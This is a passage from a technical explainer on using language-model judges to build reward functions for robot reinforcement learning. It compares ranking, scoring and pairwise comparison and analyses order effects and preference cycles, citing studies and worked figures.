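Because $\beta$ is finite, the fit can leave some of GPT-4's verdicts unsatisfied, so GPT-4 only has to be right most of the time. But step 5 makes its mistakes a larger share of the data as the reward improves. Suppose the current reward orders all 45 pairs correctly and GPT-4 gets four of them wrong. The only disagreements are then GPT-4's mistakes, and the dataset consists of those four pairs and four correct ones, so half of the data is wrong even though GPT-4's error rate is only 9%.

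When the model misranks two nearly identical runs, the mistake has little effect on the fit, because all reasonable weights give that ranking about the same probability. However, the rule for accepting new weights counts every disagreement equally, even when the runs barely differ.

Zeng and colleagues show two kinds of mistake by GPT-4. In one, all five runs stopped short of the drawer, at distances of 0.0168, 0.0205, 0.0527, 0.0589 and 0.2089. GPT-4 ranked the closest run fourth and ordered the other four correctly, so it got three of the ten pairs wrong. They attribute this to small numerical differences, but the closest run was less than a third as far from the drawer as the run ranked just above it.

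The other mistake came from the task description, "open the cabinet drawer". GPT-4 treated the drawer as either open or not. Among runs in which the drawer had moved at all, it ranked the one with the drawer least open highest, because the gripper was closest to the drawer and best aligned with it. Adding "as much as possible" to the description fixed the problem.

### When the rankings agree and the task still fails

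A reward function can rank every pair as GPT-4 does and still be of little use for training the robot, because the rewards can be too close together. In the drawer example, any $w_p$ above 2.5 puts B ahead of A. At 2.6, B's reward is 1.04 and A's is 1, so a robot that is already holding the handle gains almost nothing by pulling.

If there are no disagreements and the success rate is below a threshold (50% for one learning algorithm and 10% for the other), the system prompts GPT-4 with the runs and the reward code. GPT-4 generates a diagnosis of which stage the robot is stuck in and suggested new values for the relevant weights. When the task was to insert a peg into a hole, the suggested weights reduced the reward for approaching the peg, which the robot was already holding, and increased the reward for moving towards the hole.

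The system uses only the direction of each proposed change, not the proposed number. It repeats the random search with each of these weights restricted to values above or below its current one, and accepts a result only if it creates no new disagreement. This lets GPT-4 change how strongly the reward encourages a stage without changing how the reward ranks the runs.

The threshold requires a success rate, so self-alignment still needs a fitness measure. It uses the measure to detect problems and to decide when training can stop, but not to choose between sets of weights.

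### Results on nine tasks

Six of the nine tasks came from ManiSkill2, a set of simulated manipulation tasks: picking up a cube, picking up household objects, inserting a peg, opening a cabinet door, opening a cabinet drawer and pushing a swivel chair to a target. Zeng and colleagues trained with five random seeds on each. On five of the six tasks, policies trained with self-alignment did about as well as policies trained on the expert-written reward. On the chair task, they succeeded 84% of the time, while policies trained on the expert reward peaked at 35%. With GPT-4's original reward weights fixed, the success rate was close to zero on the cube and peg tasks.

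On the other three tasks, Zeng and colleagues compared self-alignment with Eureka.

| Task | Best success rate, Eureka | Best success rate, self-alignment | Tokens, Eureka | Tokens, self-alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a cabinet drawer | 100% | 100% | 64,698 | 15,633 |
| Push a double door open | 0% | 100% | 1,284,924 | 17,543 |
| Open scissors with two hands | 0.24% | 94.54% | 1,338,778 | 130,969 |

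The last two rows are weak evidence against Eureka. It compared its candidates' success rates after only five epochs of training each, and Zeng and colleagues note that visible progress on these tasks often takes hundreds or thousands of epochs. Eureka was therefore choosing among policies that had all barely begun training. Self-alignment instead trained one policy continuously and adjusted the reward along the way.

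It is also unclear how much the rankings contributed. When the two parts of the method were tested separately on the chair task, the success rate was 69% with fixed weights, 74% with ranking alone, 76% with GPT-4's directional advice alone, and 84% with both, with reported uncertainties of 10 to 16 points. On the cabinet-opening task, the success rate was already 97% with fixed weights, which left almost no room for improvement.

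The weights also keep changing during training. On the cube task, they first favoured approaching the cube, then grasping it, then carrying it to its target. A new policy trained from the start on only the final weights may not reach the same success rate, so the useful result is the whole sequence of reward functions, which serves as a kind of curriculum.

Since GPT-4 receives only the last step, the method can't evaluate tasks where the route matters. Zeng and colleagues give the example of walking in an S shape.

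### R*: five critics written as code

Self-alignment never changes the components that GPT-4 wrote at the start, so it can't repair a reward function that lacks a necessary term. *R\** (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) searches for the components and the weights separately. It keeps a population of reward functions built from modules. It uses a language model to rewrite individual reward functions and also swaps modules between them, much as REvolve combines components. It then adjusts the weights to match comparisons of short trajectory segments.

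The language model makes these comparisons indirectly, by writing several critic functions, programs that take two segments and pick the better one. The critics vote, and R* uses a segment pair only if at least three of five agree. Once written, the critics can label any number of pairs without another call to the model.

The rule can filter out uncertain pairs only if critics can abstain or declare a tie. If every critic had to name a winner, at least three of the five would agree on every pair and the rule would discard nothing. Voting helps in either case, as long as the critics make different mistakes. But one model writes all five critics from the same task description, so if it interprets "open the drawer" as GPT-4 did above, all five could make the same mistake.

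Li and colleagues found that, on eight simulated manipulation tasks, agents learned faster and reached higher final success rates with R*'s rewards than with Eureka's. R*'s rewards also outperformed human-designed ones.

### CoRe: code plus a learned remainder

Some goals are hard to write as code. The state of a folded cloth, for instance, takes over a hundred numbers to describe, but anyone can see in a picture whether the fold is right. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) therefore adds two rewards, one from a program written by GPT-4.1 mini and one, called the residual, from a neural network that scores an image. Each is limited to between −0.5 and 0.5 so that neither can dominate the other.

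A vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplies the comparisons for both. It receives pictures of the start and the goal, and three frames from each of two short clips. It first describes how each frame differs from the start and the goal. In a second query, it picks the clip that comes closer to completing the task, or neither, and scores each frame's completion from 0 to 1.

At regular intervals, GPT-4.1 mini writes four new reward functions, and CoRe keeps the one with the highest agreement rate on the stored verdicts. This selection takes no extra training, and the policy continues learning with the new reward. Ni and colleagues prefer this to selection by task completion because of cases like their hammer task. A reward function weighted mostly toward the nail's position may get the nail in fastest, but the robot can learn to strike it with the handle.

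The residual is trained on the same verdicts with the usual cross-entropy loss. A verdict about a whole clip doesn't show which moments in it were good, so a second loss term pushes the network's rewards within a clip to follow the completion scores of the clip's frames.

Ni and colleagues checked the verdicts against measured task completion. On average over ten tasks, 51.5% were correct, 15.0% were wrong and 33.5% stated no preference. The judge was therefore right 77% of the time when it chose. If it had guessed at random on the remaining third, it would have been right 68% of the time overall. Letting a judge abstain leaves less data but makes the rest more reliable. With single images instead of clips, the judge abstained more often and was right in 73% of its choices.

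The main experiments covered seven tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated table-top tasks for a robot arm, and three tasks that involve cloth, rope and water. This table gives mean success rates across the seven Meta-World tasks, with three runs per task.

| Reward | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, before any selection by verdicts | 53% |
| Code, after four rounds of selection | 83% |
| Residual only | 59% |
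| Code and residual (CoRe) | 99% |
| Eureka | 76% |
| Detailed reward supplied with the tasks | 99% |

The comparison between the second row and Eureka is the most informative about the judge. Both used GPT-4.1 mini and the same number of candidates, but Eureka saw the environment's source code and selected by measured task completion. Selecting by a vision-language model's verdicts worked at least as well, even though about a quarter of them were wrong. The seven-point lead isn't firm evidence that it works better, because there were only three runs per task. CoRe also used task completion to choose its first reward function, so it didn't rely on the verdicts alone.

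Adding the residual made the largest difference on the hardest tasks. On the hammer task, code alone reached 54% and the residual alone 49%, while their sum reached 98%. Stronger models helped less than combining the two. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5.4 raised the code-only result from 54.0% to 54.7%, and replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash raised the residual-only result from 49.3% to 62.6%.

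CoRe outperformed the other automated methods on the three soft-object tasks, though its lead on the rope task was only 20.6 to 20.5. The detailed reward supplied with the environment outperformed CoRe on cloth and water. CoRe's policies also transferred to a real robot arm, which opened a drawer in 90% of 20 attempts, turned a dial in 70% and hammered a nail in 80%. The best competing method succeeded in 80%, 45% and 35%.

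Ni and colleagues ran two further tests with worse input. When they added a red cube that moved randomly in the scene, success fell from 97.3% to 91.7% on sweeping an object into a hole and from 98% to 96% on hammering. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, as the judge, success was 84.0% on sweeping and 88.7% on hammering. Video-LLaVA-7B, another small model, could not produce usable verdicts.

CoRe's preferences reflect only progress towards the goal. The prompt instructs the model to favour the clip whose last frame is closer to the goal, and Ni and colleagues made the robot arm invisible in the images to avoid confusing it. Judging progress from images is valuable when no program can measure it, but with the arm hidden, the model can't detect jerky or dangerous arm movements.

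### Asking the same question ten times

Asking a language model to rank the same pair several times can show how certain its verdict is. In *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024), Muhan Lin and co-authors did this with pairs of states, fitted a score to the answers and used the change in score as the reward. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes this method and extends it to teams of agents. The model compares states rather than candidate reward functions, and its verdicts become the reward.

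Let $\sigma(s)$ be the score of state $s$, and suppose that a share $c$ of the queries prefer state $b$ to state $a$. The Bradley–Terry model gives a probability for each answer, and training minimises

$$-c \log P(b \succ a) - (1-c) \log P(a \succ b)$$

For a single pair the minimum is where the model's probability equals the observed share, $P(b \succ a) = c$. Solving for the gap in scores gives

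$$\sigma(b) - \sigma(a) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

If ten queries split 5 to 5, the gap is $\ln 1 = 0$. A split of 7 to 3 gives 0.85, and 9 to 1 gives $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. The reward for moving from one state to the next is

$$r(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \sigma(s_{t+1}) - \sigma(s_t)$$

so an agent that moves from $a$ to $b$ receives 2.2 if the model preferred $b$ nine times out of ten, and nothing if the model couldn't decide. The agent then has to rely on the environment's own reward, but at least nothing pushes it in a wrong direction.

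Many systems use the score itself as the reward, which would not have this effect. When the model's rankings of two states split 5–5, the states get equal scores, but both scores could be 3, because the fit determines only the differences between scores. The agent would then receive 3 on every step for standing still. If the reward is the change in score from one state to the next, a round trip earns nothing, as with potential-based shaping.

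Ten queries are still a small sample. A model that answers at random, with even odds, gives a split of 7 to 3 or more lopsided about a third of the time, and 9 to 1 or more lopsided about 2% of the time. Because one scoring function has to fit many pairs at once, accidental gaps tend to average out across similar states. Fitting a 10 to 0 split exactly would require an infinite gap, and only the limits of the scoring function or of its training keep the gap finite.

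The same calculation applies to two candidate reward functions if a judge compares their policies repeatedly. A 5–5 split gives them equal scores. A search still has to pick one, but the tie shows that the choice is arbitrary or that the pair needs more evidence.

### Teams of agents

With several agents, a model's repeated rankings of two states can split because neither is clearly better, but repetition treats a split as uncertainty in the model. Suppose one agent walks towards a switch that the team has to press while its teammate walks away from another. The team is now closer to one switch and further from the other, so a model that compares the states as a whole will rank them inconsistently. The resulting reward is near zero, which gives neither agent any information about whether its own move helped.

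Lin and colleagues therefore query the language model about each agent separately. They describe the states from one agent's point of view, label the others as teammates, and ask whether that agent's action helped the team. The model's answer is positive for the first agent's move and negative for the second's. They train a scoring function on the answers about each agent, and the agent's reward is again the difference in score, or zero if the agent stayed still. Agents with identical roles can share one function.

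The prompt also tells the model to assume that the teammate will do what is best for the team. In one test environment, two agents must each press a different switch to unlock a door. If each waits to see which switch the other wants, they can get stuck, and if one learns to make up for an idle partner, the partner may never learn to contribute. Under this assumption, the model rewards an agent for doing its own part regardless of what the other is doing.

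Lin and colleagues tested this in grid worlds and in Pistonball, where a row of pistons has to move a ball together. Agents learned faster and reached higher returns than they did with hand-crafted rewards for each agent. Rankings from smaller language models, which made more errors, caused no significant loss in performance. This supports the claim that the method tolerates wrong rankings, at least of the kind that small models produce on these tasks.

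### Errors that repetition can't remove

The fit tolerates some kinds of error better than others. Suppose two judges are each right in 80% of their answers. The first errs at random, with a 20% chance of being wrong each time it compares any pair. After ten queries per pair, its majority answer is wrong on only 0.6% of pairs and tied on another 2.6%. The second misunderstands one pair in five and gives the same wrong answer every time. Ten queries, or even a thousand, would leave it wrong on 20% of pairs. Its wrong verdicts are also unanimous, so the fit gives the agent its strongest rewards for moving the wrong way.

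Agreement among repeated answers therefore measures how consistent a judge is, and a consistent judge may be mistaken. Repetition can expose an error only if something relevant changes between queries. A judge that always favours the first option will give the same answer every time if the order stays the same, but will split 5 to 5 if the order alternates. Changing the wording, the video clips or the model can expose other faults. GPT-4 would probably have read "open the cabinet drawer" the same way however many times an identical query was repeated.

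In self-alignment, such an error can persist even when there is outside evidence of failure. Suppose GPT-4 always ranks a barely open drawer above a wide-open one, and the system has adjusted the reward weights to match. The success rate stays low, which triggers the request for advice. But the system accepts new weights only if they create no new disagreement with GPT-4's ranking, so it can't adopt the weights that would put the wide-open drawer first. In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues remedied this by rewriting the task description.

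## A lunar-lander test of comparing against scoring

Pairwise methods assume that a model can compare two runs better than it can score each one, which is why self-alignment used GPT-4 mainly for rankings. Yu (2026) tested this assumption in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* on Lunar Lander, the landing simulation from the second study of the alignment coefficient. The judges read descriptions of runs and never saw a reward function, but a system that compares candidate reward functions through their trained policies needs the same kind of comparison between runs.

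### Three ways to ask

The runs came from five stages of a policy's training, so they range from early crashes to good landings. Yu chose 279 checkpoints, moments at which several runs were still under way. For each of these runs, a short text described what happened from the checkpoint onward. It gave how the run ended, how often the engines fired, and the craft's position, speed and tilt at several points. This produced 2,046 descriptions and 6,792 pairs, each pair from the same checkpoint.

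Two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged the descriptions in three formats:

- scoring each description from 0 to 10;
- ranking all the descriptions from a checkpoint, with ties allowed, in two presentation orders;
- comparing two descriptions directly, with ties allowed, in both orders, for about three pairs per checkpoint.

Yu then checked how often each format ordered a pair the same way as the discounted sum of the environment's own rewards from the checkpoint onwards. A tie counted as half right, the average result of a coin flip.

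| | Flash-Lite | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of scoring | 57.1% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy of ranking | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| Accuracy of direct comparison | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with tied scores | 47% | 50% |
| Lead of ranking over scoring (points, 95% interval) | 7.2 (5.5 to 9.0) | 10.5 (8.5 to 12.5) |
| Lead of direct comparison over scoring (points, 95% interval) | 8.2 (5.3 to 11.2) | 9.9 (6.2 to 13.6) |

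Both ways of comparing beat scoring for both judges, partly because of ties. Flash gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so its scores tied half of the pairs, while its rankings tied only 2.7% of them. But ties don't explain the whole difference. If the tied pairs count as 50% correct, Flash's scores must have been right on about 61% of the other half to reach 55.3% overall, which is still below the accuracy of its rankings on all pairs. A finer scale or an average of several scores might narrow the gap.

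Direct comparison covered only 823 of the 6,792 pairs. Its accuracy is within one point of ranking's, but the two come from different samples, so the difference doesn't show which method is better. The smaller sample also makes the intervals for direct comparison wider. Flash's accuracies for direct comparison and scoring differ by 10.7 points in the table, but the reported lead is 9.9. Yu probably calculated the lead on the 823 shared pairs, where scoring would have been right about 56% of the time.

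Yu also concludes that comparing has a larger advantage over scoring when the judge is stronger. The evidence comes from ranking, since the two intervals for direct comparison overlap almost completely. Flash did 1.8 points worse than Flash-Lite at scoring, which accounts for more than half of the increase in the advantage, and 1.4 points better at ranking, which accounts for the rest.

Ranking takes the fewest calls. One call can rank eight runs, which orders all 28 pairs. Scoring the runs takes eight calls, and comparing every pair in both orders takes 56.

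### When the yardstick is wrong

The best accuracy in the table, 66%, is lower than the model's 74% agreement with people in Gran Turismo. Yu attributes much of the error to the environment's reward, which was used to measure accuracy. When one lander had crashed and the other hadn't, both judges' rankings agreed with the reward essentially every time. When one had come to rest and the other had reached the time limit, they agreed in only 62% to 66% of cases. In 76% of those timeouts, the lander was already standing still on both legs. It received no landing bonus because its engines were still firing slightly, and the goal in the judge's prompt didn't mention that the engines had to be off.

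This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The prompt asked for low fuel use and called coming to rest the ideal outcome, so a careful judge had some reason to prefer the lander with its engines off. But in an earlier run of the experiment, the descriptions wrongly called the standing landers "still flying", and the accuracies were about the same. If the judges had been favouring these landers because they had visibly landed, the wrong wording should have changed the accuracies.

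The yardstick also discounts later rewards, which isn't part of the stated goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a landing bonus 400 steps away counts for $0.99^{400}$, or 1.8%, of its value. Two runs with very different endings can therefore have nearly the same return.

A faulty reference reward lowers the measured accuracy of every format, so it is unlikely to explain why comparing was more accurate than scoring. However, some of a judge's disagreements with the reference reward may be due to faults in the reward.

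### Accurate on the wrong pairs

Accuracy also depended on how much the two runs differed in return. All three formats were close to chance when the returns were nearly the same, but comparing was 10 to 15 points more accurate than scoring when the difference was clear.

This mattered when Yu trained policies on Flash-Lite's rankings. The task also required the craft to finish on the left half of the pad, which the hand-written reward ignores. Before training, the judge preferred the left landing in 98% of left-against-right pairs, but all five policies in the first attempt crashed in every episode. Early in training, almost every pair consists of two crashes, and the descriptions lacked the speeds and leg contacts that distinguish a near-landing from a high-speed impact.

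With this information added, all five policies learned the requirement. They finished on the left in 99% of the episodes that didn't end in a crash, compared with 52% for policies trained on the hand-written reward. But they landed in only 27% of episodes, while policies trained on error-free comparisons landed in 92%. The judge was still right on only 53% of pairs of similar crashes.

A search for reward functions can also start with a round in which every policy fails. A judge that reliably distinguishes success from failure may give almost random verdicts in that round, so a test of the judge should include pairs in which both policies fail.

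### A bias that affects comparisons more than scores

Yu's descriptions were measurements, so they had little style that could sway a judge. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) studied how style affects the judgments of four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models first chose between pairs of chatbot answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of direct comparisons, but only 9% of the time when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The researchers combined verdicts from both presentation orders, so a preference for one position is unlikely to explain the difference.

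Some of this robustness comes from the same coarseness that hurt scoring on Lunar Lander. On pairs of answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well, scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while direct comparison tied in only 2% to 7%. A judge that gave every answer the same score would be unaffected by style but useless. The scores in this study did carry information, however. When an answer broke some of its formatting rules and also sounded assertive, scoring remained about as accurate as before, while the accuracy of direct comparison dropped sharply.

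The two studies are compatible. Formatting rules give a judge a fixed standard it can apply to one answer at a time. Landings differ by degree, and a judge that sees only one has little to compare it with. Tripathi and colleagues also used older, open models.

Choosing among reward functions involves both kinds of difference. Two racing agents may differ slightly in speed, but a ban on ramming other cars is closer to a rule. Policies may also have something like style. Fast, smooth movement can look competent even when the policy fails at the task, and confident comments in reward code could influence a judge that reads it. A search makes such a bias worse because each round builds on the last winner, so the features that sway the judge tend to spread. Scoring the winner separately against a list of requirements would be an easy check.

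### How order effects show up

An order effect can favour either position. With only one presentation order, nobody can tell it apart from a real difference in quality. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that two orders are enough to separate them if the judge's lean towards a position is constant. Let $q$ be the judge's preference for option A over option B and $b$ its lean towards the first position, both in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The log-odds that A wins are then

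$$\ell_{\text{first}} = q + b \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{second}} = q - b$$

depending on whether A comes first or second. Half the sum gives $q$, and half the difference gives $b$.

Suppose A wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, so $q = 0.49$ and $b = 0.90$. Without the lean toward the first option, A would win 62% of the time. Someone who had always shown A first would have seen it win 80% of the time and thought it was much better.

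Measured order effects range from small to very large. Zhang and colleagues asked three models to compare 1,000 pairs of news summaries in both orders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports the same kind of test on 1,120 pairs of answers.

| Judge | Options compared | Verdict depended on the order |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | summaries | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | summaries | 33% |
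| Claude Haiku 4.5 | summaries | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | answers | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | answers | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | answers | 76% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders for 794 of the 1,000 pairs. The prompt allowed only a one-letter reply, so the model might do better if it could reason first.

In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats political-science studies, swapping the order of the two options changed fewer than 9% of verdicts. The scores fitted to the two orders had a correlation of 0.982, so the effect on the final ranking was small. This would be expected if most reversals occur between options of similar quality, where the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that order effects are strongest. The judge had a bias towards the second option in one study and almost none in another, so a correction estimated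 on one task may not suit the next.

Ranking a whole group doesn't remove order effects. In the Lunar Lander experiment, Flash's two rankings of each group had a consistency of 0.87, compared with 0.74 for Flash-Lite. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which covers 15,000 rankings of five answers, found a small average effect. The answer in a given position was ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, where 20% would mean no effect. But the average can be small even when there are many reversals, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out.

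Scoring also has order effects when the judge uses a written rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that reordering the rubric changed the top-scoring answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even the judge with the smallest average bias changed its top answer on at least 21% of prompts.

### What to do with a reversed verdict

If A wins in one order and B in the other, a system can count a tie, average the two results or ask again.

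When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the options, the standard advice, found for example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to count a tie. In a Bradley–Terry fit, each candidate then gets half a win. Suppose a judge is always right on 70% of pairs and always picks the second option on the other 30%. If it judges each pair once, in random order, it is right 85% of the time. If it judges each pair in both orders, it gives 70% correct verdicts and 30% ties, which is also 85% if a tie counts as half right. The second query therefore doesn't raise the average accuracy, but it shows which verdicts depend only on the order and keeps them from adding noise to the ranking.

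Offering the judge a tie option is still worthwhile, because Zhang and colleagues show that you can't tell from forced choices how often a judge considers two options equal. But the models in Tripathi and colleagues' study rarely declared ties even between equally good answers, so a verdict that reverses when the order is swapped may be the only sign that two candidates are close. A reversal isn't good evidence of closeness for a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5 in the summary test, where 91% of verdicts depended on the order. In that case, the judge or the prompt needs replacing.

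*Averaging* gives the same result as declaring a tie when each candidate wins in one order. It is more useful when the judge gives probabilities, as in the 80% and 40% example, because the average can still favour one candidate.

Asking again in the same order adds little if the judge is consistent. *JEV versus LLMs* repeated 493 comparisons this way, and the winner changed in only 1.4% of them. With such a judge, the order of a third query would decide the winner, so extra queries should come in pairs, one in each order, and preferably show new runs of the two policies.

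Other judges are less stable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of answers to 29 tasks, judging each pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority, though some of this may be due to the order of the answers, which was random each time. It took 11 verdicts for their majority to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. The same judges gave the competing answers almost equal scores on average, so a stable majority doesn't imply a difference worth acting on.

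If the budget allows only one verdict per pair, the order of the two candidates should be random, as in R2S-Eval. When Yu simulated order effects that reversed about a quarter of the comparisons used in training, the policy's final return fell only from 262 to 250. But training averages over many comparisons, while a single round with five candidates has only ten.

A fixed order is much more dangerous. Suppose five equally good candidates are numbered 1 to 5, the system always shows the lower-numbered candidate first, and the judge always picks the second option. Candidate 5 wins all four of its comparisons, candidate 4 wins three, and so on down to candidate 1, which wins none. The verdicts form a ranking with no cycles, but it only reproduces the numbering.

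## When a judge's comparisons contradict each other

A judge that always picks the second option can produce a consistent ranking that doesn't reflect the quality of the candidates. A judge can also contradict itself by preferring candidate A to B, B to C, and C to A. The search then has to build on one of the three, even though the judge preferred another candidate to each of them.

### Why no scores fit a cycle

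Suppose a system must give every candidate a score so that the preferred candidate in each pair has the higher one. The cycle requires $s_A > s_B$, $s_B > s_C$ and $s_C > s_A$. Together these inequalities imply that $s_A$ is greater than itself, so no such scores exist.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, scores consistent with the preferences exist if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. The theorem is about people's majority preferences between chatbot answers, but the argument works for any options. Without cycles, one candidate must beat all the others. Otherwise every candidate would lose to another, and moving repeatedly from a candidate to one that beats it would eventually lead back to a candidate already visited, which is a cycle. The candidate that beats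 all the others gets the highest score, and the same reasoning applies to the rest.

If a judge has compared every pair, any cycle longer than three contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough to detect cycles. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

The theorem also applies to trajectories. If the judge's verdicts on clips form a cycle in a system like CoRe, no reward function, however flexible, can reproduce them all.

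A judge's comparisons can form a cycle even if none of them is a mistake. For example, this can happen when a judge compares three racing agents on speed, safety and smoothness, and prefers whichever agent is better on two of the three criteria.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A | B | C |
| Safety | B | C | A |
| Smoothness | C | A | B |

Suppose a judge prefers whichever reward function wins on more criteria. If A beats B on speed and smoothness, B beats C on speed and safety, and C beats A on safety and smoothness, the judge's preferences form a cycle. This is the Condorcet paradox, usually described with three voters instead of three criteria. Asking the judge again will not change its verdicts, so someone has to decide how much each criterion matters. A vote among several judges, such as R*'s five critic programs, can produce the same kind of cycle even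 if each judge is consistent. A single model may also switch between several orderings, which is the idea behind *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026).

Some cycles are harmless if the search needs only a winner. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example with four options in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats all three. The search can pick the fourth and ignore the cycle.

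### How many cycles chance produces

Suppose that A is really better than B and B better than C, and that each verdict is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Three verdicts can come out in eight ways, and two of these are cycles. In one, the judge is right about A–B and B–C but wrong about A–C, which has probability $p^2(1-p)$. In the other, it is wrong about the first two and right about the third, which has probability $p(1-p)^2$. The total is

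$$p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

A judge that flips a coin produces a cycle in 25% of triples, so three out of four triples look consistent even though the verdicts contain no information. At $p = 0.74$, the model's agreement rate with people in Gran Turismo, 19% of triples would be cycles. Five agents form ten triples, so at that rate a round would contain about 1.9 cycles on average. At $p = 0.9$, 9% of triples would be cycles.

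Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend summarising cycles with the coefficient of consistency, a statistic introduced by Kendall and Smith. Computing it takes only each candidate's number of wins, $w_i$. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one candidate beats the other two, and a candidate with $w_i$ wins does this in $\binom{w_i}{2}$ triples. With $n$ candidates, the number of cycles of three is therefore

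$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{w_i}{2}$$

The coefficient is $\zeta = 1 - T/T_{\max}$, where the largest possible number of cycles, $T_{\max}$, is $n(n^2-1)/24$ for odd $n$ and $n(n^2-4)/24$ for even $n$. It is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible.

The coefficient is easy to misread when there are few candidates. Five candidates can have at most five cycles, and a judge that guesses at random produces 2.5 on average, so its average coefficient is 0.5. With many candidates, random guessing gives a coefficient close to 0.

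### Cycles in real judges

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured contradictions in two older judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which compared language models' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test set. The study averaged each preference over both presentation orders and used two measures of contradiction.

The simpler measure is the percentage of instructions on which the verdicts about three answers contradict each other. It counts a narrow contradiction the same as a strong one. The other measure, called soft non-transitivity deviation, compares each observed preference with the one that a Bradley–Terry model would predict from the other two pairs. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 for each pair. The model multiplies them to get 16 to 1, so A should beat C 94% of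 the time. An observed figure of 51% would be far from that prediction, even though the three preferences would not form a cycle. The measure averages the gaps over the three pairs, using a standard distance between probabilities, and 0 means a perfect fit.

| Quality of the models that wrote the answers | GPT-4-Turbo: contradictions | GPT-4-Turbo: deviation | GPT-3.5-Turbo: contradictions | GPT-3.5-Turbo: deviation |
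|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well ahead of B, B well ahead of C | 3.98% | 0.112 | 21.37% | 0.265 |
| A close to B, B well ahead of C | 3.98% | 0.122 | 22.86% | 0.263 |
| A well ahead of B, B close to C | 5.96% | 0.134 | 22.48% | 0.259 |
| All three close | 8.45% | 0.143 | 20.87% | 0.263 |

GPT-4-Turbo contradicted itself about twice as often when all three models were close in quality. The calculation above suggests why. A judge that is right on 90% of all pairs forms cycles in 9% of triples. Raising its accuracy to 99% on only the pair furthest apart in quality cuts that rate to 1.8%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate barely depended on how close the models were and was not far below the 25% expected from coin flips. On over 96% of instructions, at least one of its three verdicts changed with the presentation order.

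Order effects explain only some of the cycles, since GPT-4-Turbo also contradicted itself on instructions where all three verdicts were the same in both orders. Averaging over both orders reduced its contradictions by 17% to 44% compared with a single random order, but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Adding a checklist of criteria to the prompt helped a little, but letting the judge reason step by step or declare ties made contradictions more common.

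The cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's comparisons of the 20 models disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged each pair's results over all instructions. Repeating each comparison with new runs, as R2S-Eval does, could have a similar effect in a search for reward functions.

Even without cycles, the ranking depended on which pairs the judge compared. AlpacaEval normally compares every model with one fixed baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of them kept the same rank throughout. A search that compares every new reward function only with the current best one has the same weakness.

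To address this, they compared every pair and fitted a Bradley–Terry model. After a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes, from 0.950 to 0.964. To save comparisons, they also designed a tournament that matches each new model with opponents near its current estimated score, much like a binary search. Each new model needs about $\log_2 n$ opponents, or 4 instead of 15 in a group of 16, and the rankings were almost as accurate.

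Results for other judges vary widely, partly because studies treat ties differently. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 on long answers to questions. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), GPT-5.2's choices between severe moral violations fit a single ranking of principles, while Llama 4's contained contradictory triples.

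Averages can also hide a few very bad cases. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports average cycle rates of 0.8% to 4.1% for four judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. But between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one cycle among the outputs being compared, and on the worst document 30.4% of triples were cycles, more than guessing would produce on average. A search for reward functions may have only one such group of candidates per round, so a low average rate is weak evidence about any particular round.

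*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) reports the lowest rate of strict cycles, 0.0% for every model on both datasets. Six small models, including GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, compared school texts by readability and student essays by quality. Brocai and Becker showed each pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the verdict reversed.

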